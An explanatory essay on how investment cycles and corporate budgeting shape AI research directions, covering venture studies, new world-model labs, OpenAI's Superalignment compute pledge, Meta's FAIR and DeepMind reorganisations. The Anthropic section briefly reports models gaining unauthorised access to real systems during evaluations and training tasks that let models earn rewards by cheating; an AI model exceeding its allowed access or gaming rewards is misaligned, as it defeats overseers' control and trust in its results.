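In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared startups first funded in hot and cold markets. They used 12,285 American startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by the number of other startups that received their first funding in the same quarter. The table gives simple averages for quarters with above-median and below-median activity. The values exclude new money raised in the initial public offering (IPO), a company's first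 sale of shares to the public.

| | Active quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups receiving first funding, per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that had an IPO | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding (IPO companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years (IPO companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

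On these averages, 100 startups from active quarters would produce ten IPOs worth about $3.8 billion in total, while 100 from quieter quarters would produce 13 worth $2.6 billion. The higher IPO rate among startups from quiet periods would help explain why many famous companies date from recessions. But the raw IPO values also depend on how high share prices were at the time.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies that went public in the same year, and adjusted for industry, age, revenue and money raised. Moving from a quarter at the 25th percentile of activity to one at the 75th still added about $54 million to a company's value at IPO. It also raised the chance of failure from 20% to 35%. When they left out startups from the dot-com boom of 1998 to 2000, the effect on failure fell by more than half but remained statistically significant, and the effect on IPO values hardly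 changed.

Another explanation is that skilled investors find the best companies in a boom while newcomers back the worst. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared deals made by the same investor, a method called investor fixed effects. The link between hot markets and failure stayed about as strong. The link with IPO values weakened but did not disappear, which suggests that individual investors changed what they backed in hot markets. The bigger successes came mainly from investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors' successes were not detectably bigger in hot markets than in cold ones, so the gloomier view of booms may be right about these investors.

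Promising technologies also attract money, and they may be riskier by nature, so hot markets could coincide with risky startups even if money had no effect on what investors chose. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore used an instrument, meaning something that shifts the supply of money but is unrelated to the quality of the ideas. Their instrument was the money raised by leveraged buyout funds five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established, profitable companies, largely with borrowed money. But they get much of their capital from the same pension funds and university endowments as venture funds do. These investors tend to decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so when buyout funds raise a lot, venture funds usually do too.

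With the instrument, the effects of hot markets on failures, IPO values and patents were all larger than in the simple comparison. The instrument gives much better evidence that money changes the choice of projects than a correlation between funding and results does. But it is valid only if buyout fundraising doesn't predict investors' appetite for risk, or how risky new inventions will be, two years later. Low interest rates could break that assumption, because they make buyouts cheaper and may also push investors towards riskier startups. In that case, the extra supply of venture money would be only part of the reason investors choose riskier projects in a boom.

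Startups can have very different outcomes even when they pursue the same idea. If ten startups copied the same untested idea, most would probably fail and one might become very valuable. This would produce the pattern that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found, even though investors had funded only one experiment. The patent evidence partly addresses this concern, since copies would presumably attract fewer citations, but it covers only the companies that went public, about one in nine. The study is strong evidence against the claim that investors in booms simply fund worse companies, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they fund imitators.

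### What investors stop funding in a recession

If plentiful money lets investors fund experiments, they should fund fewer when money is scarce. Howell, Lerner and colleagues examined this in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They matched 2.68 million patents issued to American companies between 1976 and 2017 to records of venture deals, then compared patents filed during recessions with those filed at other times.

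The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, and the money invested in them fell by 39%. Late-stage deals did not clearly fall. Venture-backed companies' share of all patents dropped by 5.6%, even after Howell and colleagues accounted for the smaller amount of venture money available.

The patents of venture-backed companies also became more ordinary in recessions. In normal times, they are about 2.5 times as likely as other patents from the same field and month to be among the 1% that later patents cite most, compared with about twice as likely in recessions. They also drew on fewer fields and cited less academic research. Howell and colleagues found these declines only among early-stage companies.

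Howell and colleagues give several reasons to think that the supply of money mattered in recessions, in addition to any fall in customer demand or shortage of good ideas. Startups that had raised money in the last six months of the boom showed no drop in patent quality once the recession began, although they faced the same customers as other startups. If weak demand were the main cause, biotechnology's share of deals should have risen in recessions and that of consumer goods should have fallen, but neither happened. The fall in early-stage deals was also among companies new to their investors. Investors kept supporting early-stage companies they had already invested in, perhaps because they were saving money for them.

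The decline in inventiveness during recessions came from a change in which startups were producing patents, as one would expect if investors were choosing safer companies. Companies that patented in both good and bad times did not become less inventive. Howell and colleagues do not rule out other causes. The period contains only five recessions, but excluding any one of them made little difference to the fall in early-stage deals. In their data, early-stage deals also fell by 34% in the first four months of the Covid-19 pandemic, while late-stage funding was much steadier.

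Startups may be unusual in this respect. Howell and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming found that listed companies shifted towards exploratory innovation in recessions. Unlike a listed company, which can pay for research out of its own revenue, a startup has to find an investor willing to back it.

### The new labs that bet against scaling language models

The AI boom is a rough test of the theory. Most of the money in frontier AI goes into scaling language models, which means training similar systems with more compute and data. In 2025 and 2026, investors also put large sums into labs whose founders think this approach will fall short. The press sometimes calls these labs neolabs. If Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are right, such companies should find it easiest to raise money in a hot market.

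The best known is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. Its founder, Yann LeCun, won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent 12 years at Meta, where he led fundamental AI research. He left in November 2025 after disagreements with Mark Zuckerberg over the direction of AI, and has called language models a dead end, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). AMI aims to build world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the consequences of actions. LeCun introduced his method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. A JEPA model learns to predict an abstract summary of what it has not yet seen, so it can ignore details that don't matter.

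AMI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) give the same figures. Cathay's venture arm co-led the round with Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the French public investment bank also invested. The company was less than three months old and, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*, had about a dozen employees.

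AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and the public not to expect quick returns. He said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project starts with fundamental research, unlike a typical AI startup, which can release a product in three months. The company has uses in mind in factories, robots and hospitals. Nabla, a medical software company LeBrun co-founded, will get early access to its research.

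David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in simulated environments without needing human-written text. At Google DeepMind, Silver was a central figure in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and he later worked on Google's Gemini language models. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that he raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia, Google and Index Ventures joined. Earlier reports had put the valuation at about $4 billion before the new money, so the $5.1 billion appears to include it. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company was still worth about $5 billion in September, when it hired six senior people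 with the title of cofounder.

Several other startups have raised money for similar reasons. The table lists the largest of these rounds alongside those of AMI and Ineffable. The figures for World Labs and General Intuition come from the Observer, and the figure for Odyssey comes from *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026).

| Company | Raised | Announced | Approach |
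|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 2026 | Reinforcement learning in simulated environments |
| AMI | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | World models |
| World Labs | $1 billion | February 2026 | World models |
| Odyssey | $310 million | June 2026 | World models |
| General Intuition | $134 million | October 2025 | World models |

These rounds fit the theory in one respect. Investors put more than a billion dollars into a company that says it will do basic research first, which is hard to imagine in 2009. Another possible explanation for the timing is that the founders' doubts about language models became more convincing in 2025, in which case investors were responding to better opportunities. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes a growing group of leading researchers who doubt that today's architecture can lead to superintelligence.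 Two of them left OpenAI to start companies, Ilya Sutskever founding Safe Superintelligence and Jerry Tworek founding Core Automation. A handful of companies from a single boom can't show which explanation is right.

The size of the rounds is inconclusive too. In the theory, an investor in a hot market gives an experimental startup a little money and waits for results. A billion dollars for a dozen people looks more like paying upfront, but compute may make even a first test very expensive. The founders may also have wanted a reserve in case investors lost interest, which is how startups behave in a cold market according to the theory. Or investors may have competed so hard for a few famous researchers that the researchers could set the price. Two Sequoia partners flew to London to meet Silver, and one, Sonya Huang, later said that fewer than a handful of people had done comparable foundational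 work.

This also suggests a limit to how adventurous the investors were. They backed unusual ideas from people with extraordinary records, and a fund can explain losing money on a Turing Award winner more easily than losing it on an unknown. An unknown researcher with an equally strange idea may have raised nothing, but failed attempts to raise money seldom make the news.

### How much variety the money buys

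The five companies in the table raised a total of about $3.6 billion. That is about a fifteenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic announced in two rounds in 2025, and less than the $5.9 billion or more that Anthropic spent on research and development compute in the first half of 2026. At the rate OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, $3.6 billion would last less than four weeks. Including Safe Superintelligence and Core Automation would raise the total, perhaps by a lot, but it would still be small compared with what OpenAI and Anthropic raise and spend.

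A research direction can still matter with a small share of the money if it is cheap to test. AMI's round would pay for about two and a half training runs at Epoch AI's estimate of what GPT-4.5's final run cost. The same money must also cover experiments and salaries, so the lab can probably find out whether its method works at a modest scale but can't match the largest language models in size. If the method works, the lab will need a much larger second round. The neolabs therefore remain exposed to financing risk, while OpenAI and Anthropic already have large revenues as well as investors.

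Funding also seems to be concentrating lower down the market, at least in India. The New Indian Express (2026), using data from the research firm Tracxn, counted 93 funding rounds for Indian AI startups in 2026 so far, against 165 in 2025, while the total raised grew by 64% to $1.84 billion. The average round therefore almost tripled, from about $7 million to $20 million. The number of rounds may have fallen less than these figures suggest, because the 2026 count seems to leave out the last months of the year. The theory predicts fewer, larger rounds when investors worry about future funding, and the newspaper reports that they had become more cautious by the autumn. But a few companies growing old enough to need more money would produce the same pattern.

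The new labs are also less varied than one might expect from their number. About 70% of the $3.6 billion went to companies building world models. These companies do differ, since AMI wants a system that can plan and reason, while Odyssey builds models that simulate physical environments. But the label may also attract imitators. LeBrun himself predicted that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding." If he is right, investors will find it harder to tell new ideas from fashionable names, and some of the money that appears to support a variety of research will go to companies following the same trend.

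Even Silver's approach overlaps with the others, because the agents he envisions would use internal world models to predict the results of their actions. It also overlaps with the work of the large labs, which already use reinforcement learning heavily to train language models, including in OpenAI's extensive post-training of GPT-5. His approach differs substantially, mainly in trying to do without the human text that those models learn from first. If it works, the large labs could adopt it quickly.

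Some companies invest in rival AI developers. Nvidia invested in AMI and Ineffable, and *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD backed Odyssey alongside Amazon, which also owns a stake in Anthropic. Google invested in Ineffable, which then chose Google's cloud service to supply its compute (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). These suppliers can profit from almost any method that needs a lot of chips, so they are willing to back several rivals at once. They have less reason to fund a method that would need far fewer chips, although no one outside these companies knows what they turned down.

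The neolabs broaden the field, but partly by moving research from one funder to another. LeCun developed his method at Meta, and Silver did much of his reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind. LeCun left as Meta was reorganising its AI work around the new Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whom he has called inexperienced. Without the boom, he might have struggled to raise a billion dollars to continue elsewhere, and his approach would have depended much more on what Meta would fund.

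## How companies choose among their own research projects

Researchers at a large lab rarely have to pitch to investors, but they compete with their colleagues. Managers divide compute among teams, set release dates, decide whom to hire and which papers can be published, and reorganise departments. Any of these decisions can end a line of research as effectively as a failed funding round, usually without a public announcement.

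### Why companies prefer results they can sell soon

Economists have long argued that companies do too little of the research whose benefits they can't keep for themselves. Let *V* be what a result is worth to everyone, *s* the share of that value the company captures, *T* the number of years until the result arrives and *r* the interest rate. Let *h* be the chance, in any year, that the company runs short of money or cancels the project. The project is then worth

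*sV* × [(1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*)]^*T*

to the company today, before costs. Suppose a lab must choose between two equally expensive projects, with an interest rate of 10%. One improves a coding product. It is worth 100 to everyone, arrives in a year, and the lab captures half of its value. The other is a new training method that is worth 1,000 but takes eight years. Rivals would copy it, so the lab captures only a tenth.

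| | Better product | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the lab, no risk of interruption | 45 | 47 |
| Worth to the lab, 15% risk each year | 39 | 13 |
| Worth to everyone, 15% risk each year | 77 | 127 |

The lab would narrowly choose the new method over the product if it were sure of finishing. With a 15% risk each year of not finishing, it values the product three times as highly as the method, although the method is still worth more to society as a whole. Keeping the method secret would let the lab capture more of the method's value, but it would have to capture about 30% to value the two equally.

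For a private lab, part of *h* is the financing risk that startups face. A lab that plans to raise money next year has another reason to prefer the product, because it can show investors the extra revenue by then. A company that pays for research from its profits faces less of this risk, but its managers may still lose patience.

Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left in August 2026 expecting more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He said his new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, though he was promoting the company at the time. Google is a founding investor, so it will still pay for some of this work.

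### Compute: OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years," although the team had no product to sell and such systems did not exist yet.

OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which had about 25 people. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to that share. The team had to compete for compute in OpenAI's regular budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers can also request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model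 controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In reply, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, described a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. That approach may work better, but it also suits a company with a release date, because the results arrive in time to be useful.

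Nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's total compute would have shrunk as the company added more. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 5% of the total a year later, and 5% would be little more than 1%.

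In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, to be used over four years, but did not say how much the team would get each year. This makes later figures hard to interpret. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute. If that means the compute OpenAI had in 2024, the team might have been roughly on schedule to receive 5% of the 2023 total each year. If it means the compute OpenAI had in 2023, the team was well behind unless OpenAI had planned to deliver most of it at the end. Either way, OpenAI dissolved the team before it had received the full amount.

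Commercial pressure may not be the whole explanation. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse afterwards, while another said it had been poor from the start. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's allocation. By then the team had neither results that managers valued nor a powerful supporter, and a project needs one or the other when its budget is reviewed every quarter.

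### Reorganisation and hiring: Meta's FAIR laboratory

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), where Yann LeCun developed his alternative to language models, lost ground in 2025. Shortly after the lab's head, Joelle Pineau, announced her departure, Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, reported former employees' claims that Meta was favouring commercially focused AI teams over long-term research. Meta called the change "a new beginning".

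On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, would join the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with the company's product teams and a new lab for its next models. The division's head, Alexandr Wang, then split it into four groups. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes FAIR's role as developing ideas that Meta could later use to train larger models. It would be hard to justify a project on those grounds if its payoff lay outside Meta's language models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had said that world models might take about a decade to mature, according to Fortune (2025).

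In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in FAIR, its AI product teams and its AI infrastructure teams. *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the company spared TBD Lab, which builds its large language models, and kept hiring for it. Meta expected most of those affected to find other jobs in the company. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. According to R&D World, people familiar with the division told CNBC that the cuts were also made because it had become bloated and FAIR was competing with product teams for compute.

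Meta's capital spending was rising steeply, but a boom can put pressure on a group like FAIR even while the company's budget grows. When managers think an extra chip is worth more in language model training, the company gives up more by leaving that chip with FAIR. The group then has to promise more than before just to keep the resources it has.

LeCun complained that product teams had passed over FAIR's new ideas for safe, proven ones, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was founding a company based on one of those ideas, so he had an interest in this version of events. But he also described how a product group lost its standing with Zuckerberg. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it emerged that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. LeCun said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved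 and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

Meta's new lab released Muse Spark in April 2026, after nine months spent rebuilding its methods. According to Fortune (2026), Meta says the new approach can match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. If Meta's figure is right, concentrating people and chips on one approach produced a real research advance, though this doesn't show what FAIR would have done with the same resources.

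FAIR itself survived under a new head, Rob Fergus. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, an AI security startup, and assigned one of them, Sanmi Koyejo, to FAIR. The other two joined Nat Friedman's part of the division, which handles AI products and applied research. According to an internal memo quoted in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), Meta hired them to keep its AI products safe as it ships them to billions of people. Research on AI security can therefore gain staff in a boom when a company sees it as necessary for its products.

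### Product deadlines and departures at Google

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the model had missed three deadlines and was still unreleased. Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not prioritizing coding. One said the mistake dated from summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were working on both.

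If the engineers are right, Google favoured research that protected its existing business over coding research that would have opened a new one, even though coding turned out to be one of the most profitable uses of AI. A company that funds research from its profits can wait longer for results, but it also has a reason to favour projects that protect those profits.

The delays then changed priorities again. One engineer said that Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganisation that shifts compute and priorities. The engineer added that coding had become a major focus. In such a period, researchers have to show that a project can help the next model. Another engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up, which presumably leaves little time for anything else.

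Projects can also lose the people who know how to run them. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had led Google's work on predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues were joining private labs before they went public, hoping their shares would make them rich. Google offered some staff large retention and equity bonuses. An investment boom can pull researchers towards whatever the private labs work on, even if their employer does not plan to cut their project.

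### Permission to publish

A company can also capture more of a result's value by delaying its publication. In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

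Google had a good commercial reason to restrict what it published. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on that work. One DeepMind researcher told a newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

The rules also seem to have affected research that would not have helped rivals build anything. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Papers that could help competitors or embarrass Google apparently could not be published quickly. The many outlets that covered these rules were all repeating the same Financial Times report, so the evidence is still the testimony of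 a handful of scientists.

Delaying papers could change which projects researchers choose, as well as when outsiders hear about the work. Published work builds a reputation that researchers can take to their next job, so a project that might never produce a paper has to offer them something else, such as a part in a successful product. Nobody outside DeepMind has measured whether delays changed researchers' choices there.

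### How patient a large company can be

Google DeepMind's work on proteins is the best-known example of a company funding research for years without much to sell. It began developing AlphaFold in 2018 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 dominated an international blind test in 2020, and John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. DeepMind gave away more than 200 million predictions. Hassabis's decision to do so reportedly caused friction inside Google because the project brought in little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*.

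AlphaFold would have looked like a poor investment in the earlier calculation, because its benefits went mostly to people outside DeepMind. But DeepMind had decisive proof that it worked two years after the project began, and each round of the blind test gave managers a reason to continue. John Moult, who co-founded the test, said the company had picked a problem where it could see clearly whether it had succeeded. AlphaFold therefore shows that a rich company can fund a project without sales, but it is weaker evidence that one would wait eight years for a project with no clear measure of progress.

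In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within the past year, and almost a quarter of those who were full-time DeepMind staff had left the company. Some moved to Gemini, some to research on enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics, and some to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said its strategy of focusing on grand challenges with concrete goals "has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems to help scientists in many fields.

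DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Outside scientists were not worried, because the project had largely met its goal and other groups were extending its work. Debora Marks of Harvard said she would have done the same. But biologists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work, or how molecules bind to them. DeepMind could have made these problems its next grand challenge, and its decision not to keep a dedicated team on them is at least consistent with it assigning more of its staff to Gemini.

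A week later, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence, while a Google spokesperson said it would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that little had changed, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. The practical test of DeepMind's independence will be whether it starts another long project that does not depend on Gemini.

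### When Anthropic moved staff to security

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large shift of staff away from work that brings in revenue. In early April 2026, the company's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer.

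The effort began more than three months before Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The company says it acted in April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using many more autonomous agents.

Anthropic also slowed its training work that month. It froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks its models train on, for about a month while it rebuilt the system that manages them. Some tasks let a model earn rewards by cheating, and the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for several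 more weeks.

These security decisions took time away from new features when customers wanted more from Anthropic, so revenue can't have been the immediate reason for them. But security also protects revenue, because Anthropic's best model is its most valuable asset and could be stolen, and because business customers need to trust the company with their data. The case is therefore better evidence that labs will sacrifice short-term sales than that they will fund work with no commercial value. The shift was also temporary, whereas OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team four years of support.

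Anthropic's security effort could override other work, including research, and gave teams a definite point at which they could stop. OpenAI had pledged its team a percentage of compute that nobody had defined, and the team had to ask for compute every quarter. Anthropic also publishes some of its safety goals, partly because many of them require people in different departments to work together. OpenAI's pledge was public too, so publicity alone does not protect a project.

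### How little outsiders can see

None of these companies publishes how much compute each research team receives, so almost everything known about these decisions comes from company statements or from staff who mostly speak anonymously. Nolan's report relies on three current DeepMind employees and one former employee. The only account of Anthropic's reassignments is its own, which it gave a month after disclosing an embarrassing failure and two months before filing to go public.

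People whose projects lost out are more likely to leave and complain, which may make long-term research look worse off than it is. But employees can also have strong reasons to keep quiet, which may have the opposite effect. When Kahn wrote about Superalignment, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing it.

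Companies also dropped research projects before the AI boom, but nobody outside them knows how many. Without that number, the cases from 2023 to 2026 can show how companies choose between projects, but not how much the boom changed those choices.

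## How company money affects what the wider field studies

Universities and public institutes still write most AI papers, so companies can reshape the field only by influencing people they don't employ. This influence is easier to trace than decisions inside the labs, because most of these people publish their work. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) counted the institutions behind AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Companies made up about a tenth of those institutions, ten times their share in other fields on arXiv.

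### How the money reaches other researchers

Companies influence outside research most directly through grants. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These figures are minimums, because some authors forget to name their funders and many don't count free computing time as funding. Company researchers also often write papers with academics. In Klinger and colleagues' data, 60% of the papers involving a company also had an author at a university or other educational institution.

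A company can influence research through grants without asking for anything in return. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe this process, called industrial selection, in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Honest researchers take varied approaches, and a company funds those whose approach suits it without interfering in their work. The funded researchers publish more, win promotion and train more students, so their approach spreads even though nobody has changed their mind. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, tobacco, soft drinks and social media, and nobody has measured how much industrial selection happens in AI.

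Companies also hire academics. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in a 2023 *Science* article, summarised in Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, that about 70% of people with a new doctorate in AI went to work in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Research faculty numbers had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while industry hiring had risen eightfold. That leaves fewer academics to train students and choose their topics.

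Moving to a company may also change researchers' work. The literature review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less novel and less cited their papers became. But *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) notes that an earlier study by Jurowetzki's group found a surge in citations just after the move. Companies tend to recruit people at a high point in their careers, so some decline would be likely wherever they worked. Companies may also keep these researchers' best later work secret.

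Companies also control most of the compute. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and that 96% of the largest models in a given year came from industry. Industry still produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI could not identify any from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI work) at a time, and about 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

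Academics who need more than this often have to get it from a company. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), lists cloud credits, joint projects, student internships and paid access to commercial models as ways to do so. Paid access lets a researcher study how a model answers questions, but usually not how its developer trained it. A public alternative is growing slowly. A pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and data, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Anthropic spent as much on compute every 17 hours in the first half of 2026, although the NSF award pays for operations rather than a large stock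 of chips.

The fourth route is shared tools and benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. Much of the field writes its models in PyTorch, which Meta first developed, or TensorFlow, which Google first developed. Both are free and make it much easier to try the methods they support well. Benchmarks affect what researchers study because a method that does badly on the usual tests is hard to publish. Nur Ahmed worries that if industry's benchmarks dominate, young academics will follow industry's lead instead of trying something different.

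### The hardware lottery

Cheap tools and chips can lead researchers to favour a method for reasons unrelated to its quality. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. As Klinger and colleagues summarise her account, researchers adopt an idea partly because suitable hardware, software and data happen to exist. By the 1980s, scientists had introduced the main concepts of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data. They could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when GPUs, which chip companies had designed for video games, became powerful enough.

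Suppose two methods are equally promising, but one runs ten times faster on the chips a university owns. A group can run 50 experiments a year with the faster method and five with the slower one. The faster method will probably have better results, so more students will choose it. Chip designers and programmers then improve their products for the method that most people use, which makes it 20 times faster than the other, so its early lead in speed grows as an early lead in funding does.

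Game players, not AI companies, paid for the early GPUs, so nobody was steering AI research when deep learning first benefited from them. Once companies and investors saw deep learning succeed, they deliberately paid for the data, software and data centers that suited it. Today's capital spending supports large language models in the same way, and a method that needs a different kind of chip gets little help from it.

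Hooker's hardware lottery argument explains why researchers may never have tested some alternatives to deep learning properly. It is also a good reason to distrust a comparison between a method with years of engineering behind it and one without. It does not show that any of the neglected methods would have worked better, because deep learning might have outperformed them on other hardware too.

### Has AI research become narrower?

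Klinger and colleagues tried to find out whether AI research had narrowed. From 1.84 million papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020, they picked out about 100,000 on AI. They used an algorithm to sort the words in the abstracts into topics, and about 560 were left after they removed those made of generic academic phrases. They then measured thematic diversity, or how widely papers are spread over topics, in three ways.

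One of these, the Rao-Stirling index, depends on the size of each topic and on how different the topics are. If *p*ᵢ is topic *i*'s share of the field and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, the index is

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ,

added up over all pairs of different topics. Klinger and colleagues treated topics as close together if they often appeared in the same papers. The balance measure uses only the shares, and the Weitzman measure uses only the distances.

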